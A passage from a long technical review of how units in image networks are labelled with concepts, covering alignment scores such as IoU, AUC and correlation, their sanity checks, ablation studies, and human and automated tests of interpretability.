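Precision fails when labels are added, because an extra label cannot turn a correct active picture into a wrong one. Recall fails when labels are deleted at random, because the deletion removes active and inactive examples in equal proportion, so the score is about as likely to rise as to fall. Correlation also fails if researchers calculate it on a sample in which half the inputs are the ones that activate the unit most strongly. Adding labels then lowered the score for only 60.3% of units, because such a sample makes correlation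 behave more like precision.

Precision remains popular partly because people only have to look at the pictures that activate the unit. To compute IoU or recall, they also have to find the concept in all the other pictures.

### Why rare concepts cause trouble

The other failures occur mainly because most concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 100,000 pictures, and a unit is active on exactly those. If we wrongly label 100 more pictures with the concept, the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, because label and unit still agree on 99,900 pictures. With yes-or-no labels, the paper's AUC is the average of the share of active pictures that have the label and the share of inactive pictures that don't. The first share stays at 100% and the second falls to 99.9%, so the AUC drops by 0.0005, which is too little to count.

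Missing labels have a similar effect on the ordinary AUC. If we delete 50 of the 100 labels, the 50 unlabelled examples are far outnumbered by the 99,900 pictures that really lack the concept, so the AUC stays above 0.999. A label that covers only half of what a unit detects can therefore get an almost perfect score.

Results on real units fit this explanation. Extra labels lowered the paper's AUC for only 30% of output units in an ImageNet classifier, where each category appears in 0.1% of the pictures. They lowered it for every unit tested in a bird classifier whose concepts each appear in at least 5% of the pictures.

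Kopf and colleagues use the ordinary AUC to compare generated pictures with photographs. Its insensitivity to missing labels is partly an advantage here, because some of the photographs may contain the concept without a label for it. But it also means the score can't show when a label is too narrow.

### The same checks with pixel masks

None of the eight sets used pixel masks. The labels applied to whole pictures or, in language models, to single words or word fragments. We can apply the checks to the lamp and sky units in the earlier worked example, which have masks of 50,000 pixels:

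| Unit | Original IoU | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.052 |
| Sky | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.025 |

IoU easily passes the test for lamps but barely changes when sky labels are missing. The sky unit's mask lies entirely inside the sky and is far smaller, so its IoU equals its recall, and randomly deleting labels hardly changes recall. The fixed threshold that limits the IoU of large concepts therefore also makes the score less sensitive to labels that are too narrow.

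The same weakness probably explains IoU's worst result in the paper. When labels were missing, IoU fell for only 57% of a scene classifier's output units, which would happen if each unit counted as active on far fewer pictures than contained its scene. The average of 93.6% doesn't show this poor result. The average also favours IoU because it includes two sets of hidden units for which the researchers had used IoU to choose the "correct" concept.

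In practice, a label that is too broad includes related things, such as bears in a label for pets, rather than random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether this matters by replacing the random changes with narrower and broader ImageNet categories. IoU still fell for 91.6% of units with the narrower categories and 99.8% with the broader ones.

They describe passing both checks as necessary for a good score, but not sufficient. For example, cosine similarity passed both, but adding 1 to every activation in a bird classifier left cosine similarity almost unable to match units with their concepts, and its result in the test described next fell from 0.90 to 0.04. The added constant makes no difference to the network, because the next layer can cancel it.

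### Units whose function is known

For their second test, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with a known correct label, mostly the outputs of trained classifiers. They scored every unit against every label and measured how well each score ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. The result is itself an AUPRC, which is 1 if all correct pairs come first. These are averages over ten sets of units, with the scores under their ordinary names:

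| Score | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC, label predicts unit | 0.841 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.814 |
| Recall | 0.804 |
| AUC, label predicts unit | 0.765 |
| AUC, unit predicts label | 0.757 |
| Precision | 0.672 |

Without the two language models, correlation averages 0.85 and IoU 0.77, so the gap between the two scores is no smaller for image models alone. Recall does nearly as well as IoU even though it failed a sanity check, so the two tests agree only loosely.

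The results depend heavily on which wrong labels are available. For the 1,000 outputs of an ImageNet classifier, precision, IoU and correlation all reached at least 0.998. Adding 400 units for broader categories, along with their labels, reduced correlation to 0.940, IoU to 0.876 and precision to 0.083. A unit for one breed of dog also has perfect precision for "dog", which let many wrong pairs score as high as the right ones.

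This test covered only output units, so it provides less evidence about hidden units. Training pushes a classifier's outputs to match labels, and Oikarinen and colleagues caution that hidden units may differ systematically from output units. None of the ten sets in this test used pixel masks either. Bykov and colleagues' test on segmentation networks used pixel masks, but it also covered only output units.

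### What a fixed threshold discards

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that correlation does better because turning activations into "active" and "inactive" loses information. In the table of eight pictures, the fourth shows a dog and has an activation of 4. If that activation fell to 0, the correlation would drop from 0.54 to 0.35, but the IoU would stay at 0.40 because 4 and 0 are both below the threshold.

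A threshold can also be useful. If the first picture's activation rose from 10 to 100, the unit would respond even more strongly to a dog, but the correlation would fall to 0.41 because one extreme value would dominate the calculation. The IoU would again stay the same.

IoU depends heavily on the choice of threshold. It would be 0.25 if only the first picture counted as active, and 0.67 if the first six did. Researchers who use the same thresholding rule for every unit will therefore underrate some of them.

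Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, search for the best threshold for each unit and concept instead. They studied networks that outline objects in street scenes, using pixel labels. At each threshold, they average the IoU of the two masks with the IoU of everything outside them:

m = ½ ( |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L| + |M′ ∩ L′| / |M′ ∪ L′| )

Here M′ and L′ are the pixels outside the unit's mask and outside the concept. The researchers assign each unit the concept and threshold that give the highest m. They then calculate the share of units with m above each cutoff from 0.5 to 1, and take the area under the resulting curve. After rescaling, this area, which they call the Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC), equals the average of 2(m − 0.5) over all units, with units below 0.5 counted as zero.

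The method removes the size limit on large concepts, because a sky unit's mask can grow to cover the sky. It also handles units whose outputs are only 0 or 1. If such a unit outputs 1 at more than 0.5% of positions, Network Dissection sets the threshold at 1, nothing exceeds it, and the mask is empty. In one layer of such units, the standard settings labeled 4 of 25 units, and the new method labeled 20.

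Losch and colleagues also argue that m is less biased towards large concepts than IoU. For a unit they had trained to detect hair, IoU ranked "torso" first (0.07) and "painted" second (0.06), while m ranked "person" first (0.57) and "hair" second (0.55). The m ranking is better, although it still does not put the trained label first, and its high values are misleading. For a rare concept, nearly all pixels lie outside both masks, so the second half of the formula is close to 1 however well the unit matches the concept. An m of 0.55 then corresponds to an IoU of only about 0.10.

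On Broden's labels, ordinary layers had an AUiC below 0.05. Their true alignment may be lower still, because searching over thresholds gives even meaningless units more chances to match a concept. Losch and colleagues also measured how well each match survives a change in the threshold, on a scale where 1 means that the threshold doesn't matter. Ordinary layers scored at most 0.10, so their matches depended heavily on the threshold.

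### When scores disagree about hidden units

Nobody knows the correct labels for hidden units, but we can check how often the scores agree. Bykov and colleagues compared IoU and AUC on a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using the ADE pictures in Broden. In the last convolutional layer, labels chosen by IoU had an average IoU of 0.058 and an average AUC of 0.84. Labels chosen by AUC had a higher average AUC (0.90) but an average IoU of only 0.006. One layer earlier, labels chosen by IoU had an average AUC of 0.55, barely above chance (0.5).

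For one unit in that earlier layer, IoU chose "car" and AUC chose "ocean", which had an IoU of 0 even though ocean pictures were among those with the highest average activation. The unit may respond moderately across a whole seascape without reaching its threshold anywhere. Bykov and colleagues see such cases as a weakness of IoU, but AUC has a weakness too. When they allowed combinations of two concepts, the average AUC rose to 0.997 while the IoU fell to 0.002, probably because many combinations matched very few pictures.

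Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found larger disagreements. They studied about 5,200 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers, using the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly. One unit looks like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most, 59 showed one, a precision of 0.98. It also scored 0.92 on a common selectivity index:

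(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the average activation on butterflies and μ₂ the average on everything else. A value of 0.92 means that butterflies activated the unit 24 times as strongly on average.

At this threshold, only 59 of the collection's 1,241 butterfly pictures activate the unit, a recall of 5%, and 72 of the other butterfly pictures didn't activate it at all. The IoU over whole pictures is 59/1,242, or 0.05. Lowering the threshold includes more butterflies but adds far more other pictures, because they outnumber butterflies by 580 to 1. The gap between the share of butterflies and the share of other pictures that activate the unit peaks at 0.82, but at that threshold roughly 99% of the pictures that activate the unit show something else.

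An IoU of 0.05 shows that the match is poor, but not whether the unit misses butterflies, responds to other pictures, or both. A unit that was active on every butterfly and on nearly 25,000 other pictures would have the same IoU. Someone who wants to use the unit to detect butterflies would need to know which errors it makes, so precision and recall are worth reporting alongside IoU.

The same arithmetic weakens an earlier result in favour of low-scoring units. The airplane unit had an accuracy of 85.6%. If that accuracy held both for pictures with an airplane and for those without, and one picture in 100 showed an airplane, only about 6% of the pictures the unit flagged would contain one.

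Gale and colleagues also examined three units with the highest IoU for "bus" in GoogLeNet and VGG-16. None reached a precision of 0.75 on the 60 images that activated it most. This comparison is less direct because the IoUs came from Broden's pixel labels and the precision from ImageNet's categories. A street scene with a bus in it counts as a mistake if its ImageNet label is something else.

They conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, but accept that this depends on what "detector" means. One standard they consider reasonable requires a unit to have, at some threshold, more hits than either misses or false alarms. Any unit that meets this standard has an IoU above one third, since the union is made up of hits, misses and false alarms. Network Dissection's cutoff is 0.04, and even the best example on its website, with an IoU of 0.293, fails the standard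 when scored on pixels.

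## Whether the network uses a unit as its label suggests

A unit could meet the strict standard that Gale and colleagues consider reasonable for an object detector and still have no effect on the network's answers, because calculating an alignment score doesn't involve the layers after the unit.

### Activity and influence

Suppose a small scene classifier computes its score for "bedroom" from three units:

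bedroom = 3 × bed + 0 × lamp − 2 × tree

The lamp unit's weight is zero, so the score would be the same without it, even if it outlines every lamp perfectly. The tree unit lowers the score. All three units could still have the same IoU.

The network may also use a unit to detect something that appears with the labelled concept. For example, the activations of a unit that responds to white, folded fabric would overlap with many areas labelled "bed", but later layers might also use the unit to recognise laundries.

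Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measure a unit's contribution to an output. A simple version multiplies the unit's activation h by how fast the output y changes with it:

contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

In the bedroom example, an activation of 10 gives a contribution of 30 for the bed unit, 0 for the lamp unit and −20 for the tree unit. Melander and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find groups of channels in a ResNet-50 that act together, once from contributions and once from activations. When they switched off channels to stop the network recognising a chosen class, they needed to switch off fewer with the groups based on contributions than with those based on activations.

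Freiesleben's second condition for representing a concept is that removing the unit must impair what the network does with the concept. He argues that having a concept means being able to do certain things with it, as a child who has learned addition can solve new sums. To test the condition, researchers have to remove units and see how the network's behavior changes.

### Selective units and average accuracy

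Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units one at a time from three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten categories of CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They removed each unit by setting its whole activation map to zero, then measured how much the network's error on new pictures increased. They compared this increase with the unit's class selectivity, using the index on which the monarch butterfly unit scored 0.92.

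Removal tests did not show that selective units were especially important. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095 in the digit network. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, mostly because of early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, also conclude that such units are not critical to accuracy on new pictures.

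Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units may be misleading. However, they measured selectivity for classes rather than for concepts such as "snow", and they say their results may not apply to concepts. A snow unit that helps to recognise ski resorts, igloos and glaciers could have low class selectivity but a high IoU with snow. They also measured the damage from removing a unit over all classes together, which can hide a large effect on a few of them.

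### Damage to single classes

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and ResNet-18 but measured accuracy separately for each class. Removing a bed unit from the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but reduced accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

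The average barely moves because there are 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Even if removing a unit made the network miss every image of one class, the average would fall by at most 0.27 points, provided no other class suffered.

Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced accuracy on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly finds that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

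Judging a unit by whichever of the 365 classes loses the most accuracy when it is removed exaggerates the unit's importance, because some class will lose a few points by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, by rotating the layer, setting one rotated coordinate to zero and rotating back. Removing real units lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing random directions did, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

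The two studies are compatible. In the scene-trained AlexNet, removing units with higher class selectivity or IoU tended to reduce overall accuracy less, in line with the earlier result, but to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Average accuracy over classes is therefore a poor measure of a specialised unit's effect.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether alignment scores can predict what a unit is used for. Using three AlexNets, they trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoUs with all the Broden concepts, which scene class would be harmed most by removing the unit. They then tested it on two other AlexNets with different starting weights. It was right for 38.7% of units, compared with 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random. Alignment scores therefore help predict a unit's use. But the classifier used about 1,200 scores per unit, so the result doesn't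 show how well the single best label would predict the most harmed class. Predictions from class selectivity were almost as accurate (38.1%).

### Removing several units at once

Freiesleben finds these results unconvincing. He puts the average loss in class accuracy at around 8%, with 50% as an extreme case. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units from a ResNet would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes.

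Zhou and colleagues removed units from AlexNet one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced the network's accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made almost no difference. The researchers apparently chose the units and measured the drop on the same images, which would exaggerate the effect.

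Bau and colleagues avoided this problem in 2020 by ranking the units on training pictures and measuring the damage on others. For each scene class, they tested how well VGG-16 could tell it from all the other classes, weighting both sides equally, so that guessing would score 50%. These are the results for ski resorts, after removing some of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer:

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
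|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, an accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises only about 7%. Results were similar for other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 units instead reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

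Bau and colleagues found that the four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. These labels make sense, but they chose the units by their effect and read the labels afterwards, and many other outdoor concepts would have seemed just as fitting. They also found that units among the four most important for many classes tended to have higher IoUs than units important to one class or none. This connects alignment with use across the layer, but doesn't show that the network uses a particular unit for the concept in its label.

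A more direct test of Freiesleben's condition is to choose units by their label and then remove them. Bau and colleagues did this in a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings remained, and parts of them that trees had hidden became visible. Freiesleben considers earlier work of this kind a strong step in the right direction.

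The scene classifier has no output for trees or airplanes, so the same test would need a prediction about scenes. For example, researchers could remove every airplane unit and check whether accuracy falls more on airfields and hangars than on kitchens.

### Units that can replace each other

Removing units one at a time can also understate their importance. Suppose a later layer uses the higher activation of two units that respond to the same lamps. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the information about lamps. A ranking based on single removals would put both units near the bottom.

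Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raise this problem and add that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. They therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises the units' average class selectivity. Reducing selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet by more than two percentage points. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity to about a twentieth of its original value lowered accuracy by only about two points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

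Networks can therefore classify pictures well with few class-selective units. This doesn't show that an ordinary network doesn't use its selective units, because the new training produced different networks. Leavitt and Morcos also didn't measure how well units align with concepts such as snow or beds.

### Unnatural activations

Setting a unit to zero can create a combination of activations that no picture would produce. For example, suppose two units always respond to snow together, with values of either (0, 0) or (10, 10). Setting the first unit to zero turns (10, 10) into (0, 10), which never occurred during training. If accuracy then falls, the cause may be this unfamiliar combination rather than the loss of information about snow.

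Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that a related intervention has the same problem. Replacing some units' values with their values from another input will eventually produce unnatural combinations, except in special cases such as when the units vary independently within fixed ranges. This can be harmless, for example when an intervention adds v to the activations h and the next layer multiplies them by a matrix W with Wv = 0, so that W(h + v) = Wh. In other cases, the intervention activates pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive, and the network may then give the answer researchers expected for a different reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides cases in which the misleading interventions are known, so that researchers can test methods for detecting them.

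A unit's activation can be replaced with its average or with its activation on another input, instead of zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a study of language models, prefers these replacements because they keep the network closer to its usual state. But when Morcos and colleagues compared zero with the average in CIFAR-10 networks, the average did more damage, possibly because ReLU already sets many activations to zero. For example, a unit with an activation of 0 on 95% of pictures and 20 on the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes.

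Unnatural activations probably don't explain most of the ski resort result. Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all classes by only 0.7 points, whereas a general disruption should have harmed many other classes too.

### Units that respond to what is missing

A unit can also depend on a concept that is nowhere in the picture. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to a picture lowers the unit's activation. A network can do this with a negative weight. For example, a unit that helps to tell Irish setters from Sussex spaniels might compute

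ReLU(2 × red coat − 3 × spaniel snout)

If the coat unit has an activation of 4 and there is no spaniel snout, the result is 8. If the snout unit has an activation of 2, the result falls to 2.

Overlap with masks can't reveal that spaniel snouts suppress the unit. The pictures that activate the unit most contain no snouts, so there are no snout pixels to compare with its mask. The unit is inactive on a snout alone, but it is also inactive on a teapot, which has no influence on it, so both concepts have an IoU of zero with the unit. A formula such as "red coat AND NOT spaniel snout" doesn't solve the problem, because it only means that the unit's mask avoids snout pixels, not that snouts suppress the unit.

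To measure suppression, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 ImageNet pictures that activated each unit most strongly and pasted a patch 48 pixels wide into a random corner of each. They compared random patches with patches from the image regions that activated the unit most and least. The table shows the average activations in the final layer before the classification layers. Activation scales differ between networks, so values are comparable only within a column.

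| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

They also tested the exclusions in Mu and Andreas's formulas by pasting in the concept that followed "NOT". On average, the excluded concepts did not suppress the units. In VGG-19 units with such a formula, the average activation was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches. In ResNet-50, both averages were 0.15.

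The least activating patches had a significant effect on all 512 units tested in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. These counts are less surprising than they look because the researchers searched for the patches that lowered activation most. Their definition also doesn't require the patches to show anything people have a word for, so almost any unit with some negative weights would probably qualify. The VGG-19 averages also appear to include negative values that a ReLU would later set to zero, so part of the drop may never reach later layers.

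A second experiment measured the effect on ResNet-50's answers. For each correctly classified picture, Hesse and colleagues found the most important unit in the second-to-last layer and pasted eight of its least activating patches along the border. This changed 84% of the answers, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another breed of dog can also add evidence for that breed. When the researchers prevented the patches from raising any unit's activation, the least activating patches changed 8.2% of the answers and random patches changed 3.5%. This is better evidence that suppression affects the answers, though the effect is much smaller.

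The absence of a concept can also affect a network's answers in practice. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch and no malignant one did. They applied a standard correction that penalises the network for basing the answer "benign" on the patch. When they then put patches on the malignant lesions instead, the network recognised only 17% of them, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When they also penalised the network for relying on the patch's absence, the figure rose to 43%.

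### Checking a label with generated pictures

Another way to test a label is to make new pictures of the concept and see whether they activate the unit. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) build this check into the labelling. They first select units whose strongest activations are far above their median activation. For each unit, they take the 20 pictures that activate it most, crop them to the active region, and group similar crops. CLIP then proposes two labels for each group, and an image generator makes pictures from each label.

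A label's activation rate is the share of generated pictures that activate the unit above its top 1% threshold. For one unit in a ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 98% and "small round beards" only 26%, although both labels came from pictures that strongly activated the unit.

In a ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' labels had an average rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for Network Dissection. However, they calculated the 86% after discarding every label below the initial average. If four labels had rates of 20%, 40%, 80% and 100%, this would raise the average from 60% to 90% without improving any label. Their method scored 73% without this verification step. That figure is fairer to compare with the other methods, though selecting units with clear preferences may still give their method an advantage.

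The activation rate is a form of recall, so a unit that responds to all curly fur could pass with the label "poodle". Zaigrajew and colleagues made the opposite change by removing the labelled object from photographs. Besides the volcano, they erased a steam train, and the activation of the unit labelled "steam train" fell almost to zero.

Both tests change the picture and measure the unit's response, so a label can pass them even if later layers don't use the unit. Ji and colleagues therefore also removed a ResNet-50 unit that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Accuracy fell mostly on cats and related animals, as the label would suggest. They report a similar pattern in a vision transformer. They don't report how often a verified label correctly predicts which classes will lose accuracy.

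## Whether people can understand the units that score well

A label is of little use if people can't tell from it what the unit does, even if it correctly predicts which classes the network loses. Bau and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which units align with a set of human-interpretable concepts. This definition does not refer to anyone's understanding of the units.

This definition is useful because others can check the result. Two researchers with the same network, pictures and labels will get the same number, and that number can be low, as it was for rotated units.

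The definition also assumes that people understand a unit once it has a matching name. Oikarinen and colleagues set a more demanding goal for explanations, which should let a person approximate how the unit's activation depends on the input, including what leaves the unit inactive. The lamp unit in the earlier example would do badly by this standard, because its name leaves 80% of its mask unexplained.

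### Votes on the labels

Bau and colleagues checked their labels with raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each unit of a scene-trained AlexNet, raters saw 15 pictures with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, along with a word or short phrase. They voted yes or no on whether the phrase described most of the highlighted regions. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people, and the raters didn't know which were which.

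The human-written phrases came from the 2014 survey of the same kind of network. Zhou and colleagues explain that three people had described each unit and stated their confidence. The researchers kept the most common description, or the most confident one if the three disagreed. Raters then judged whether this description was valid, and the comparison included only units whose descriptions they accepted.

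| Layer | Human-written labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to the Broden dataset, because its colour and texture labels could match good descriptions of only a minority of units. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of the method's labels for units that people had described as objects, but only 39% for units described as textures.

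These percentages cover only units that people had already managed to describe, which leaves out 62 of the 256 units in the fifth layer. If raters had rejected the method's labels for all 62, its acceptance rate would have been 54% instead of 71%. The same calculation gives 22% for the first layer. The selection also favoured the human-written labels, because each had already passed one vote.

Raters saw only the patches with the strongest responses, so their votes measured precision and could not show whether a label was too broad. The votes also could not settle some disagreements between people and the method. For one fourth-layer unit, people wrote "windows" and the method chose "chequered", but both labels could describe the same 15 patches. To decide between them, raters would need to know how the unit responds to a chequered tablecloth and to a window with a single pane.

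The study also doesn't show whether labels with a higher IoU received more votes. It probably included many units that fall below the 0.04 cutoff. On MIT's results page for a scene-trained AlexNet, only 102 fifth-layer units meet the cutoff, whereas this comparison included 194. If the two layers are similar, at least 92 of the units that people could describe did not meet the method's cutoff for detectors.

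### Two kinds of error

Some of those 92 units may respond to a clear concept that Broden has no label for. For example, people described another fourth-layer unit as responding to "horizontal lines", while the method labelled it "crosswalk". Suppose the people were right, and the unit's mask covers 50,000 pixels, all on horizontal lines. Of these, 2,000 are on crosswalks and the other 48,000 are on blinds, stairs and shelves. If crosswalks cover 20,000 pixels in total, the IoU with "crosswalk" is 2,000 / (50,000 + 20,000 − 2,000), or about 0.03. The unit would fail the cutoff even though its behaviour is easy to describe.

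The opposite error occurs when a unit responds to several things but passes the test for only one of them. Zhou and colleagues show the best units for various objects in each network. One GoogLeNet unit responds to jets and white ellipsoids, and another responds to horses and dogs. The researchers describe these as generalisations of a concept, which seems fair for horses and dogs. But someone who knew the first unit only as an airplane detector would not expect it to respond to other white, rounded objects.

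The cutoff allows much worse cases. Suppose a unit's mask is split equally among twelve unrelated concepts, each covering as many pixels as the whole mask. The IoU with each concept is 1/23, or 0.043, so the unit passes for all twelve, but the method reports only one of them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes a separate measure of whether a unit's example pictures contain several distinct meanings, which could flag such units.

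Raters can be wrong too, so when they disagree with IoU about a unit, we can't assume that they are right. Raters who saw only the pictures that most strongly activate Zhou and colleagues' "head" direction would probably accept that label, even though a single unit matches heads better over the whole dataset.

### Predicting which picture activates a unit

Researchers can also measure understanding without concept labels by asking people to predict a unit's response. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested 767 units from nine networks. In each trial, participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did. They then chose which of two new pictures activated it more. About 30 people judged each unit.

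Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A unit that detects horizontal lines could do well in this test even if nobody had a word for them, so the test avoids the first kind of error.

Choosing between the two new pictures was easy, however, because they came from the extremes of the unit's activations over ImageNet. The researchers repeated the test on two networks with less extreme pictures, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations and the matching low percentiles. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and it fell almost to chance when computer-generated examples replaced the photographs. Units that were easy to predict in the original test were not reliably easy to predict in the new one. People had apparently learned what activates a unit most, but little about the rest of its behaviour.

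The harder test could be unfair if a unit's weaker activations have a different cause from those in the examples. The researchers argue that this is not the case, since activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. But a smooth distribution can combine responses to different things, and in the earlier work on activation clusters, many units matched different concepts at different activation levels.

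### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing people is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had a program make the choice. It uses DreamSim, a model tuned to judge the similarity of pictures as people do. For each new picture q, the program calculates

d(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating examples − average similarity to the weakly activating ones

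If q₊ is the new picture that activates the unit more and q₋ the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α · (d(q₊) − d(q₋)))

The constant α controls how confident the program is, and the researchers set it using human results for 5% of the units. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is its average p over 20 trials. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had introduced a similar program that compares the new pictures only with the strongly activating examples.

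The machine scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human results for individual units. The estimated maximum was 0.82, because each human score came from only about 30 answers. The researchers also used the program to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks. New participants did much better on the units it had rated easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units from 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). In one ResNet-50, the average rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training pictures, then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours and later replaces them with more complex ones.

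The same network scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. People can therefore partly predict how an untrained unit behaves, so a high score doesn't show that a unit learned a meaningful concept in training.

### Single units and learned directions

Participants can also choose correctly without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating examples show monkeys and so does one of the new pictures, the other picture must be the answer, whatever the unit responds to. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by taking the weakly activating examples from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories.

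They mainly wanted to compare single units with learned directions. They tested 80 units in a ResNet-50 and 80 in a VGG-16. For each unit, they collected the 300 pictures that activated it most and broke down the layer's activations on those pictures into ten directions. They then tested the direction that was most often the strongest. The table shows how often participants chose correctly.

| Network | Weakly activating examples | Single units | Learned directions |
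|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | related categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | related categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People predicted the learned directions better than the single units in every comparison. The selection favored the directions somewhat, because the researchers chose the most common of ten patterns but picked the units at random. In a small test with their program, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between single units and sparse autoencoder features, so the advantage may depend on how researchers find the directions.

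The two networks did about equally well on single units, but ResNet-50 did better on learned directions. Colin and colleagues explain that ResNet-50 spreads its features over more units, so testing single units makes it seem less interpretable than it is.

### How much of the accuracy comes from elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do without useful examples of what activates a unit. They replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's activation range and kept the weakly activating ones. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

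In the 2023 study, the ResNet scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the transformer is more interpretable, because it exceeds its baseline by about 26 points, compared with 23 for the ResNet.

This reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Suppose people always answer correctly when they understand a unit, and otherwise do as well as participants without useful examples. If u is the share of trials in which they understand the unit and b is the baseline, then

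accuracy = u + (1 − u) · b

Solving for u gives 57.5% for the ResNet and 56.9% for the transformer, which are nearly equal. The control experiment therefore shows that the original ranking was unreliable, but not that the opposite ranking is correct.

### Pointing and describing

To keep participants from answering by elimination, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks for sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Participants first saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. A click scored 50 if the heatmap's value there equalled the picture's average, and 100 if it equalled the picture's maximum. In the other task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

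| Network | Training | Median click score | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | human labels | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | human labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | no labels | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | no labels | 71.0 | 3.68 |

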